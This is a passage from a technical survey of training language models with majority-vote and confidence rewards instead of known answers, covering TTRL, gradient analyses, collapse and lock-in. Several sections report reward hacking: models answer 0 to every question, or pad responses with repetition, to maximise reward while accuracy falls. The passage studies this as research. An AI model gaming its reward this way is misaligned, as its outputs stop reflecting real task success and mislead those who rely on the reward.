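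Grading errors are more dangerous when a model can learn to trigger them. Egashira and colleagues used one grader that wrongly rewarded responses for the word "python". Pass@1 fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under an accurate grader. In an experiment by Zhao and colleagues, a language-model judge wrongly approved responses with certain generic openings, and 94.26% of the trained model's outputs became "Thought Process:". The model was so repeatable that checking whether its outputs agreed would not have revealed the failure.

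False negatives can reduce variety. If a checker accepts "0.5" but rejects "1/2", training favours one way of writing the same answer. Chen and colleagues found that extracting answers more leniently improved the base model's score on every benchmark, and they attribute part of RLVR's early gains to learning the expected format. Learning the format makes a model's output more uniform without improving its mathematics.

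False positives matter most for methods that emphasize rare successes. If a grader accepts one wrong response in a group of 16 and rejects the rest, that response has an advantage of about +3.9 under GRPO and +15 under MaxRL. False positives also distort calibration rewards, because the model learns to predict whether the grader will accept an answer rather than whether the answer is correct. With RLCR, the best stated confidence for an answer with probability p of being correct becomes a + Jp instead of p, where a is the share of wrong answers the grader accepts and J is the share of correct answers it accepts minus a. If the grader accepts 20% of wrong answers and every correct one, the best stated confidence for an answer with a 5% chance of being right is 24%.

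## Rewarding agreement with the majority answer

A majority-vote reward treats the model's most frequent answer to a question as correct, even if it makes up less than half of the model's answers. Training can therefore use any question with a short final answer, including questions that nobody has solved. The most frequent answer is often wrong, yet in several experiments this training raised accuracy almost as much as training on known answers.

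### Preferring frequent answers to rare ones

Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, trained on pairs of responses. For each mathematics question, their method samples eight responses, counts the final answers, and pairs a response that has the most frequent answer with one that has the least frequent. It then applies a form of direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other without giving each rollout a reward. In the first round, the method skips questions where the top answer has less than half the votes. It weights each remaining pair by

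w = (V⁺ − V⁻) / k

where V⁺ and V⁻ are the votes for the two answers and k is the number of samples. A 7–1 vote gives a weight of 0.75, and a 4–4 split gives zero.

Prasad and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B for two rounds on training questions from GSM8K and MATH (a set of competition problems) and on questions written by a model. They compared the result with a similar method that built its pairs from known answers. The table gives accuracy in percent on separate test questions.

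| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Known answers, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, one response | 41.2 | 61.0 | 63.9 | 64.3 |
| GSM8K, vote of eight | 51.8 | 71.5 | 71.1 | 72.6 |
| MATH, one response | 14.5 | 17.4 | 19.7 | 20.3 |
| MATH, vote of eight | 18.2 | 25.7 | 24.6 | 26.9 |

After one round of training, a single response on GSM8K was more accurate than a vote over eight responses from the starting model. The second round improved single responses but not votes. Prasad and colleagues suggest that voting helps less when a model is more consistent.

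The minimum vote share also affected accuracy. On MATH, lowering it from 50% to 10% increased the number of pairs from 1,800 to 6,700 but reduced accuracy after the first round from 17.4% to 15.4%. Raising it to 70% gave cleaner pairs, but only about 700, and accuracy fell to 14.8%.

### Test-time reinforcement learning

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the majority vote as a reward in GRPO. The name stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the test questions without their answers. For each question, the model samples 64 responses and a program extracts the final answer from each. The most frequent answer becomes the label, and each response receives a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 otherwise. The method then keeps 32 of the 64 responses, computes their advantages and updates the model. When training returns to the question,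 the method takes a new vote from the updated model's responses, so the label can change.

Small test sets need many repetitions, so Zuo and colleagues trained for 80 episodes on AIME 2024, 30 on AMC (another competition set) and 10 on MATH-500. The resulting scores show how well a model adapts to a fixed set of questions, whereas benchmarks usually test it on unseen ones. However, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one benchmark also improved its accuracy on the others.

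### One group of eight samples

Suppose the correct answer to a question is 15, and eight samples give 12 four times, 15 three times and 9 once. The majority-vote reward is 1 for the four 12s and 0 for the rest, so its mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. The gold reward, which uses the known answer, has a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of about 0.484.

| Answer | Samples | Majority-vote advantage | Gold advantage |
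|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | +1 | −0.77 |
| 15 (correct) | 3 | −1 | +1.29 |
| 9 | 1 | −1 | −0.77 |

The majority-vote reward makes the wrong answer 12 more likely and the correct answer less likely. It matches the gold reward on only one of the eight samples, the one whose answer is 9. If the correct answer were 12, the two rewards would be identical.

The three 15s also receive the same reward as the single 9, although 15 was nearly the most common answer. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes majority voting for discarding this information. Prasad and colleagues' method would reduce this problem here, because it would pair a 12 with the 9, with a weight of 3/8, and leave out the 15s.

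*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two possible causes of the wrong label. The model's most likely answer may be 12, in which case more samples make the wrong label more certain. Or its most likely answer may be 15 by a small margin, and 12 won by chance. If the model gives 15 with probability 45% and 12 with probability 40%, 12 wins the vote about 36% of the time with eight samples, 31% with 64 and 4% with 1,000. The votes alone cannot show which cause applies, because a model that is consistently wrong produces the same lopsided count as one that is consistently right.

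Chance errors are most common when the vote is close, and *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) warns that training on a weak consensus can amplify noise. Wang and colleagues therefore designed a method that updates more cautiously on close votes. It matched or beat the best of three earlier methods in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark, though every method collapsed in two of those 24.

### TTRL's results

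Zuo and colleagues compared each trained model with the same model before training. The table gives pass@1 in percent, averaged over 16 responses per question. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
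| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 34.8 → 56.6 | 60.5 → 80.5 | 31.8 → 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

Zuo and colleagues also compared TTRL with models that other groups had trained on known answers. With greedy decoding, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 65.0% on the three mathematics sets after TTRL. Oat-Zero-7B, trained from the same base model on 8,900 labelled problems, averaged 62.0%. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is uneven because only the TTRL model trained on the test questions. For a fairer comparison, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 questions with the true answers. TTRL's accuracy curve came close to the curve from this training.

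Some of these gains probably reflect better formatting and shorter responses. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 25.9% on the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels and 36.3% on the middle level, so something other than difficulty was lowering its scores. After TTRL on the easiest level alone, accuracy there rose to 71.2%, and the average response shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. Responses were limited to 3,072 tokens, so the untrained model may often have reached the limit before finishing its answer.

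Models already trained to follow instructions gain less than base models. In *TTVS*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2026) ran TTRL on three Qwen2.5 instruct models, whose average accuracy over four benchmarks rose by 5 to 7 points. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 74.0% to 79.5% on MATH-500. The base version gained 20 points in Zuo and colleagues' experiments but reached almost the same score, 80.5%. The two groups used different sampling settings, but the similar final scores suggest that ordinary instruction training also provides much of what the base model gained.

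Wang and colleagues reported accuracy at the end of training rather than at its best point. Across five models and six benchmarks, TTRL improved accuracy in 23 of 30 runs and reduced it in four. The other three runs collapsed, a failure the next section covers. On the four mathematics sets with free-form answers, 18 of 20 runs improved. On GPQA and the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro, both multiple-choice, only five of ten did. In the worst completed run, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's accuracy on the MMLU-Pro questions fell from 39.5% to 10.9%.

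### How can a model exceed the vote that trained it?

TTRL made the model's single responses more accurate than its original majority vote. On MATH-500, a vote over 64 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right 66.4% of the time before training and 85.2% afterwards, and a single response from the trained model was right 83.4% of the time. If training had only made the model always give its original majority answer, single-response accuracy would have risen only to 66.4%.

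Zuo and colleagues point out that the labels improve as the model does. That explains how an improvement could continue, but not why the model's answers would begin to move towards the right one on a question where the majority answer is wrong.

They also describe a "Lucky Hit" effect, in which a wrong response still receives the correct reward of 0 because it differs from the wrong label. When the label is wrong, only the samples that match it and the samples that are correct receive incorrect rewards. Together these make up 4/8 + 3/8 of the group of eight, but the share is much smaller when wrong answers are scattered. At the start of training on AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's most frequent answer accounted for only 16.6% of its samples. The vote gave the right label for 37% of questions, but 92% of the individual rewards were correct.

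The 92% reward accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because the model was right on only about 13% of attempts. A rule that gave every response a reward of 0 would have been correct about 87% of the time and taught the model nothing. GRPO also gives large advantages to small groups of rewarded responses. If 5 of 32 responses match a wrong label, each receives an advantage of +2.32, while the other 27 receive −0.43. Training on that question then most strongly reinforces a wrong answer, even though most of the rewards are correct.

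### Learning from the other questions

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that looking at one question at a time is misleading. Each training step adds up the gradients (directions in which to change the model's weights) from a whole batch of questions, then makes a single change to weights that all the questions share. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, they found that a question's own gradient caused less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question.

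Suppose most samples on the jacket question give the wrong answer, €96, but the batch also contains many percentage problems that most samples correctly solve by dividing. The update makes division more likely on those problems, and probably on the jacket question too. The wrong label on the jacket question has the opposite effect, but it is only one of many contributions to the update.

Wilson and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-4B-Base, with 256 questions per step and 16 responses per question. In the first batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 of the questions they could compare. They estimated from the gradients that the majority-vote update still raised the expected gold reward on 82% of those 76.

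They then trained the model for 20 steps and tested it on 134 of the hardest MATH-500 problems, almost none of which were in the training set. The majority answer was initially wrong on 66 of these problems and became right on 13 of them (19.7%). Resampling from an unchanged model would correct about 7% of wrong majorities by chance. Only 3 of the 68 right majorities became wrong. The numbers are small, but the labels for these problems could not have caused the corrections, because the model did not train on them.

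### Shrinkage and misdirection

A wrong label does little harm if the other questions outweigh it, but a batch can contain many wrong labels. Wilson and colleagues compare the total majority-vote update, G_mv, with the update that gold rewards would give on the same responses:

G_mv = (1 − β)·G_gold + E

Here E is perpendicular to G_gold. The coefficient β measures shrinkage, the part of the gold update that is missing. Shrinkage acts roughly like a lower learning rate. The length of E relative to that of G_gold measures misdirection, and only misdirection changes the update's direction.

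How large E becomes depends on whether the errors on different questions point the same way. If B gradients have typical length s and an average pairwise alignment ρ (0 for unrelated directions, 1 for identical ones), the length of their sum is

s·√(B(1 + (B − 1)ρ))

Wilson and colleagues call errors coherent if they share a direction across questions and incoherent if they are unrelated. A hundred identical gradients of length 1 add up to a length of 100, while a hundred unrelated ones add up to a length of about 10. The useful signal is partly shared between questions, so as the batch grows, it outgrows incoherent errors but not coherent ones.

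The next table shows the angles between the majority-vote and gold updates, calculated with their formula for an invented case in which 40% of questions have wrong labels. In this case, β is zero, an error is as long as a typical gold gradient, and the gold gradients have an alignment of 0.02.

| Questions in the batch | Incoherent errors | Coherent errors (alignment 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 29° | 30° |
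| 256 | 14° | 24° |
| 2,560 | 5° | 22° |

With incoherent errors, the angle goes to zero as the batch grows, even though 40% of the labels are still wrong. With coherent errors, the angle never falls below about 22°.

In Qwen3-4B-Base, the errors were close to the incoherent case. On questions with a correct majority, the gold gradients had an average alignment of 0.022. The majority-vote errors had an alignment of 0.0004 or less, about the same as the gradients from a purely random reward.

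### Comparing the two updates

Wilson and colleagues checked the update directions on five models. They stored a compressed gradient for every response, so they could compute the update for any reward from the same samples. They measured agreement by the cosine between two updates, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. Even two gold updates from different questions do not agree perfectly, because much of each gradient is specific to its question. The researchers therefore split the questions into halves and compared the majority-vote update from one half with the gold update from the other. If both rewards train the model in the same way, this cosine should match the cosine between two gold updates.

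They also corrected for the limited number of questions. With X for the majority–gold cosine across halves, Y for gold–gold and Z for majority–majority, the corrected cosine is

c = X / √(YZ)

| Model | Gold–gold | Majority–gold | Corrected cosine (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988–1.006) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965–1.043) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968–1.021) |
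| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921–1.072) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940–1.073) |

Sampling error can push the estimate above 1. The match is very close for the Qwen models, but the evidence from the Llama models is weaker. A true cosine of 0.92, just inside the lower end of one interval, would mean an angle of about 23°.

The comparison also leaves out questions on which every response gets the same gold reward, because their gold gradient is zero. These made up 92 of the 256 questions for Qwen3-4B-Base. The majority-vote reward often still affects them, for example by favouring one of several wrong answers. When Wilson and colleagues included them, the corrected cosine stayed near 1, at 0.985, but misdirection in the actual batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75 times the length of the gold update.

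### Random flips and flips by a rule

Random mistakes should be fairly harmless if the pattern of wrong labels matters more than their number. Suppose each gold reward flips with probability ε. Both error probabilities in the earlier formula for grader errors, J = 1 − a − b, then equal ε, so J = 1 − 2ε. Ignoring the division by the standard deviation, the expected update is the gold update multiplied by J, so its direction is unchanged for any ε below one half. The random part of the mistakes averages out over a large batch.

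On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Wilson and colleagues compared random reward flips with flips that followed a rule. The rule took rewards from the longest correct responses and gave them to the shortest wrong ones. The entries are corrected cosines with the gold update.

| Share of rewards flipped | At random | By the length rule |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

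The result for random flips at 30% was too noisy for a confidence interval. Flips by the rule favour shorter responses on every question, so the errors add up across the batch. At a flip rate of about 30%, they make the update point slightly away from the gold direction. Majority voting gave the wrong reward to 7.5% of this model's responses, but these errors mostly differed from question to question, and the corrected cosine was 0.997.

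Rewards with a general preference did slightly worse. A learned reward model scored 0.982, and a confidence-based reward scored 0.969 after a correction for response length.

### Where the match ends

The match between the two updates holds only for single steps from the same model. Over 20 steps of training Qwen3-4B-Base, majority-vote rewards raised the accuracy of a 64-sample vote on all of MATH-500 from 74.7% to 77.2%, while gold rewards raised it to 84.5%. The gains in single-response accuracy were much closer, at 23.7 points with majority-vote rewards and 26.2 with gold rewards. Majority-vote training therefore mostly sharpened the model, making its existing majority answers more frequent, and corrected fewer wrong majorities than gold training did.

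Doubling the batch to 512 questions did not close the gap, so the cause is probably not that individual steps point in the wrong direction. Small errors shared across steps may add up over time. The average cosine between the errors at different steps was 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for gold gradients, and the total error grew slightly faster than it would have if the errors were unrelated.

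The age of the labels also matters. At step 20, Wilson and colleagues replaced the current model's votes with votes from the original model. The old votes were right on 33% of questions and the new ones on 35%, but the old votes delivered 63% of the gold update, compared with 98% for the new ones. This supports TTRL's practice of voting again throughout training.

The training runs used one model and lasted only 26 steps. Qwen models can also improve with rewards unrelated to correctness, so success on them is weak evidence that a reward is good. Wilson and colleagues collected four other published majority-vote runs, by Shafayat and colleagues, which achieved between 55% and 100% of the gain from known answers. The lowest figure came from the largest model, Qwen3-14B-Base.

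The batch argument also fits TTRL's AIME result less well than its MATH-500 result. Wilson and colleagues estimated that, on three models, the shared part of the gold gradients begins to dominate at 37 to 66 questions. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, and TTRL trained on them for 80 episodes. Wilson and colleagues warn that reusing the same questions could let errors accumulate.

They also expect majority voting to fail when a widespread misconception causes the same error on many questions. If a model added the discount back in every percentage problem, the wrong labels would all reinforce the same method, and a larger batch would not help. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a cycle in which a popular wrong answer earns rewards and gains a larger share of the vote in each round.

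## How majority-vote and confidence rewards go wrong

A majority-vote reward can teach a model to give the same answer to every question. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on science problems with this reward and published two of its responses from step 846. In one, the model had to work out how to prepare a sucrose solution of a given concentration with 100 grams of water. It calculated the correct mass of sucrose, 68.4 grams, but gave 0 as its final answer. In the other, it derived the correct formula for the maximum speed of a wheel and again answered 0. Both responses received the full reward of 1 because the other responses to the same question also ended in 0.

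Collapse is a failure in which the reward stays high while accuracy falls, often because the model gives one answer to everything. A majority-vote reward is at its maximum whenever all responses to a question agree, even if they are wrong. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) warned that a model could exploit this by answering 0 to every mathematics problem. Under GRPO, every advantage is then zero, so the reward gives the model no signal to change its answers.

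Accuracy often rises before it collapses. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat and colleagues, 2025) reports early gains followed by reward hacking and collapse as training continued. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-3B improved on science questions at first but collapsed after 500 steps. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct became less accurate on mathematics while its reward rose. Only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra mathematical pretraining, improved with majority voting and kept its gains.

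Wrong labels alone do not explain the collapse. In a separate experiment, Rahman and colleagues replaced the known answers to 70% of the training questions with the model's own most frequent wrong answers, and Qwen models still improved in mathematics and science. Those labels stayed fixed throughout training, whereas majority-vote labels change with the model, so if its responses drift towards 0, the labels do too. Updating the labels during training helped in Wilson and colleagues' short runs, but it can do damage later.

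### Agreement and confidence

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, use the term intrinsic for rewards that come only from the model being trained, and divide them into two families. Rewards in the first family measure agreement among samples. The majority-vote reward for a response y to question x is

r(x, y) = 1(ans(y) = maj(y₁, …, y_N))

where ans(y) is the final answer of y and maj is the most frequent final answer among N samples. Rewards in the second family measure the model's confidence while it writes. One of them is the negative of the average entropy:

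r(x, y) = −(1/|y|) Σₜ H(π(· | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁))

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the response, and H is the entropy of the next-token distribution at each position. The reward is highest, at zero, when the model is certain of every token. A confidence reward can also apply to open-ended writing, because it does not require a program to extract and compare final answers.

One variant of the confidence reward multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in the response, and another averages their logarithms. A third, called self-certainty, measures how far each next-token distribution is from uniform. These variants all rely on the model being more confident when it is right.

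### The sharpening theorem

He and colleagues argue that all these rewards do the same thing in the long run, which is to sharpen the model's initial preferences. Their main proof covers majority voting. It starts from the usual objective, the average reward minus β times the KL distance from a reference policy, for which the best policy has a known form. It multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(r/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With a reward of 1 for the majority answer and 0 for all others, the probability p of the majority answer becomes

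p* = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Suppose β is 0.5 and the model answers €96 to the jacket question 40% of the time. Since e² is about 7.39, the new probability of €96 is 2.96/(2.96 + 0.60), or about 0.83. If the correct answer, €100, started at 30%, it falls to about 8%. The formula doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so €100 would have risen to 83% if it had been the answer that started at 40%.

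Under the best policy for a fixed reward, the majority answer has a probability of 0.83, and one real update moves the model only part of the way there. But training repeats the process from the updated model. If every update went the full distance, the probability would rise from 0.83 to 0.97 and then to 0.996. He and colleagues prove that it converges to 1 if the majority answer never changes and every update makes that answer more probable. The entropy of the model's final answers would then be zero, but responses that give the majority answer keep their relative probabilities, so in theory the model could still reach it by various methods.

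The proof treats the current policy as the reference at each step. If the KL penalty were instead measured against the original model throughout, the optimum would stay at 0.83, so a strong penalty could prevent full sharpening. In practice the penalty is usually much weaker. Rahman and colleagues set β to 0.001, which puts the optimum so close to 1 that the difference is negligible.

The first assumption is harder to reconcile with experiments. TTRL made the majority vote itself more accurate, which would be impossible if majority answers never changed. The theorem considers one question by itself, but in ordinary training, updates from other questions also affect the answer.

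He and colleagues tested both situations with a confidence reward. They first trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 MATH-500 problems, one at a time. In 22 cases the model's greedy answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and training only made the model more confident in it. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. They then trained on six problems where the highest-reward response was usually wrong, again one at a time, and tested the model on two problems outside the training set. Both test answers changed from wrong to right, but these were the same two problems the model had corrected when trained on them directly, so they may have been unusually easy to correct.

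### Rise and fall in long training runs

To study longer training, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, and tested it on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023. At first, majority-vote training matched or exceeded training on known answers. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising, but accuracy on all three tests fell, and the majority-vote rewards agreed less often with rewards based on the known answers.

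The researchers varied the sampling temperature, the mini-batch size, the KL penalty and the number of rollouts for five intrinsic rewards. Accuracy eventually fell under nearly all the settings. When they combined the most stable choices for majority voting in one extended run, the model still collapsed after around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data.

The five rewards failed in different ways. Multiplying token probabilities favours short responses. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the product is about 0.35 for 10 tokens and 0.00003 for 100, and the model trained with this reward gave answers that were too brief. The two rewards that average over tokens, one based on entropy and one on log-probability, favour long responses, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict and adding more copies raises the average confidence. Models trained with these rewards filled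 their responses with repetition. Models trained with majority voting or self-certainty degraded most slowly and did not collapse during the first pass through the data.

Rahman et al. got a much worse result with self-certainty, which led to collapse on every combination of model and subject they tried. On mathematics, even Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B collapsed after about 200 steps. He et al. had tuned the settings separately for each reward, which may explain part of the difference. This possibility also suggests that a confidence reward is risky for anyone without known answers, because tuning requires a way to tell when accuracy is falling.

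He et al. conclude that collapse is inevitable and that settings affect only its timing, but in their own results, more than 80% of the rewards for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a distilled model, agreed with the gold reward throughout majority-vote training. The model might have collapsed in a longer run, but the experiment does not show that it would.

### Why small datasets are safer

Reward hacking depends strongly on the number of training questions. He et al. trained the same model on random subsets of DAPO-17k for 600 steps, using batches of 32 questions. Runs with 32 or 128 questions remained stable, while those with 512 or more showed reward hacking. In three repetitions with different random seeds, the model always collapsed with 512 questions and never with 32.

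Training on a small set of questions with wrong majority answers did not cause collapse. The researchers selected 32 questions on which the majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 steps, none of the labels were correct, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 had improved. This agrees with Wilson and colleagues' finding that a model can benefit from a question with a wrong label, although here there were few correct labels to outweigh the wrong ones. Some of the gain may have come from learning the answer format.

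He and colleagues suggest that training on a small dataset changes the model's behaviour on those questions and little else. After 600 steps, the KL distance from the original model was 0.057 with 32 questions and about twice that with 512. Another possible reason is that training on a small dataset almost stops once the advantages reach zero. With 32 questions, this happens early because the model sees each one 600 times and soon gives the same answer in every rollout. With 16,384 questions, the model sees each one only about once, so new disagreements between rollouts keep producing updates, and an answer that earns the reward on every question has time to spread.

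Test-time training usually involves small datasets, which could explain why TTRL's published results rarely show collapse. When He and colleagues trained on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, accuracy on both AMC 2023 and AIME 2024 rose and then stayed stable. But runs on small test sets can still collapse, as three of Wang and colleagues' 30 TTRL runs did.

### The starting model

He et al. also use the timing of collapse to predict how much a model will gain from ordinary RLVR. Their Model Collapse Step is the number of majority-vote training steps before fewer than 1% of the rewards agree with the gold reward. Across seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, those that collapsed later gained more on AIME 2024 from ordinary RLVR. The Model Collapse Step predicted these gains at least as well as the gap between pass@256 and pass@1, another common indicator of how much a model can learn.

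The test takes relatively little compute because aggressive settings make models collapse sooner. The seven models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps, and the whole comparison used 1.19 billion tokens. Training all seven on known answers would have taken 6.66 billion. However, three of the models collapsed within 22 steps and the other four lasted at least 112, so the correlation may mostly reflect a difference between two groups. He and colleagues also say that the measure doesn't require known answers, but they define it by comparing rewards with the gold reward, which does. Someone without known answers would need a different sign of collapse, such as identical answers to unrelated questions.

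If the starting model matters this much, preparing it better should help. Rahman and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.2-3B, using 43,500 mathematics questions with worked solutions. They trained one version to write out long reasoning before the solution and another to write only the solution. When both versions were then trained with majority-vote rewards, only the first improved on new questions. The improvement was larger when the model had first been trained on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text.

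The proposed explanation is based on faithfulness, meaning whether the written reasoning supports the final answer. The unprepared Llama model often gave a correct answer after reasoning that did not lead to it, and a language-model judge rated its responses as less faithful than those of the Qwen models. Preparing the Llama model by training it on written reasoning raised this rating. The collapsed Qwen2.5-3B is an extreme case of unfaithful reasoning, since it derived 68.4 grams but answered 0. The experiments do not show that faithfulness itself prevents collapse, because the preparation also improved the model in other ways.

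### Lock-in on a single question

Collapse affects the whole model, but training can go wrong on a single question much earlier. Lock-in is the point after which the model's answer to a question no longer changes, right or wrong. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for the chance that each answer wins. It studies multiple-choice questions where the model outputs only a letter, so the model's policy on a question consists of one score for each option.

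At each step the model samples G answers. The score of answer a then moves in proportion to

(Nₐ/G)·(1(a = L) − f)

where Nₐ is the number of votes for a, L is the answer with the most votes, and f is its share. If eight samples split 4–3–1, the three changes are +0.25, −0.19 and −0.06, multiplied by the learning rate. The gap between the two leading answers grows by 0.44 on this scale. If the next eight samples happen to favour the second answer by 4–3, the gap shrinks by the same amount.

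A close race therefore depends on luck in the first few groups. Once one answer is clearly ahead, it wins most of the votes, and each win increases its lead. In simulations with two close leaders, 90% of runs had their last change of leader long before the typical run locked in. For small steps, the chance that the runner-up wins is

1 − Φ(gap / (σ√η))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the gap is the initial difference between the two leading scores. The effective step size η is the learning rate multiplied by how strongly an update moves the gap. σ measures the accumulated randomness of the votes.

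In one simulated case, with G = 8 and η = 0.02, the runner-up won 30% of the time. According to the formula, a step size one quarter as large would reduce this to about 15%, because random variation averages out over more votes. This helps only if the leader is correct. The leader was wrong and the runner-up was right on 113 of the 500 questions that Hwang and colleagues used for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct.

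### How shared parameters change the race

The formula above assumes that the scores can change independently. In a real network they depend on the same parameters, so an update that lowers the scores of options A and C may also move those of B and D. Suppose B leads, D is second, and B's score is more closely tied than D's to the scores of A and C. As training lowers A and C, B's score falls too, and D can overtake it. Hwang and colleagues call this effect spillover and measure it with the kernel, a table that gives the change in each answer's score when training pushes on any other.

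Spillover adds a shift S to the initial gap, so the runner-up's chance becomes

1 − Φ((gap + S) / (σ√η))

with σ adjusted for the extra randomness. If S is negative and larger in size than the gap, the runner-up is the favourite. A smaller learning rate reduces the randomness but not S, so with very small steps, spillover settles nearly every race in advance. The example of a runner-up's chance falling from 30% to 15% therefore applies only when there is no spillover.

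Hwang and colleagues tested their predictions on 500 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro for each of three models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters. In most runs, they trained the model on a single question until one letter reached a probability of 95%. Before training, they measured the kernel and simulated the race 2,000 times. They judged the predictions by the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower scores are better.

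Although the simulation did not use the outcomes, its Brier score was 0.057 to 0.084 lower (better) than that of a logistic regression fitted to them. The formula with spillover was nearly as accurate as the simulation, as long as the two leaders stayed ahead of the other options. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the formula scored 0.146 on these questions with spillover and 0.243 without it, barely better than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%. The simulation's probabilities were too extreme for the two smaller models and too cautious for the largest.

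Lock-in appeared to be permanent. In the runs that continued for 300 steps, the leading answer stayed the most common on all 1,792 questions that had reached the 95% threshold.

Training on several questions together made the initial leader lose more often. In sets of 64, it won on 68% of questions, compared with 83% when the same questions did not share parameters. Questions that settled on an answer early pushed the others towards the same letter, even though option B in one question has nothing to do with option B in another. This is the harmful side of the sharing that Wilson and colleagues described. An update on one question can teach the model a method that helps with others, but it can also make the model favour a particular letter, or the number 0, on other questions.

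Hwang and colleagues trained models that answered without writing any reasoning first, and they left out clipping and the KL penalty. The results could differ for longer responses, since a change in reasoning can affect many answers at once.

### The correct-answer extinction window

A similar pattern appears in free-form mathematics. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked individual problems as three models trained with TTRL. On the MATH-500 problems that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got less accurate on or never learned to solve, the correct answer initially won the vote about 58% of the time, but almost never did by the last third of training. The extinction window is the early period when the correct answer is still common enough to recover.

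The flip rate tracks this period by measuring how often the majority answer changes from one step to the next. It rises while answers compete and falls once one dominates. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500, the correct answer appeared in 41.1% of samples while the flip rate was high and in 3.3% after it had fallen. The flip rate can be computed without known answers, so it can provide a warning of lock-in during training, but it also falls when the model settles on the right answer.

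The damage depends strongly on the model. The table gives the shares of MATH-500 problems that Lin and colleagues classed as learned and as degraded, where degraded means that accuracy on the problem fell during training.

| Model | Degraded | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 53.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.8% | 0.4% |

The degraded problems cannot all have changed from correct to incorrect, although Lin and colleagues describe them that way. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 43.9% to 52.1% with TTRL. If it had got 53.8% of the problems completely wrong at the end, its accuracy could not have exceeded 46.2%. Either many of the degraded problems were still partly solved or the 52.1% was measured earlier in training. The comparison with learned problems is also uneven, since that category covers only problems the model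 could not solve before. The table still shows that average accuracy can rise while the model gets worse at many individual problems.

### Protecting minority answers

Lin and colleagues' fix, TTRL-Guard, acts on three kinds of problems. When the majority answer keeps changing, the method reduces the reward for matching it. It also gives a small reward to other answers that have at least a quarter of the votes. In a 4–3–1 split, the answer with three votes gets this reward, but the answer with one vote does not. When a problem once had competing answers but now has a dominant one, the method skips some of its updates. This slows the reinforcement of a wrong answer but cannot bring back a correct answer that has already disappeared.

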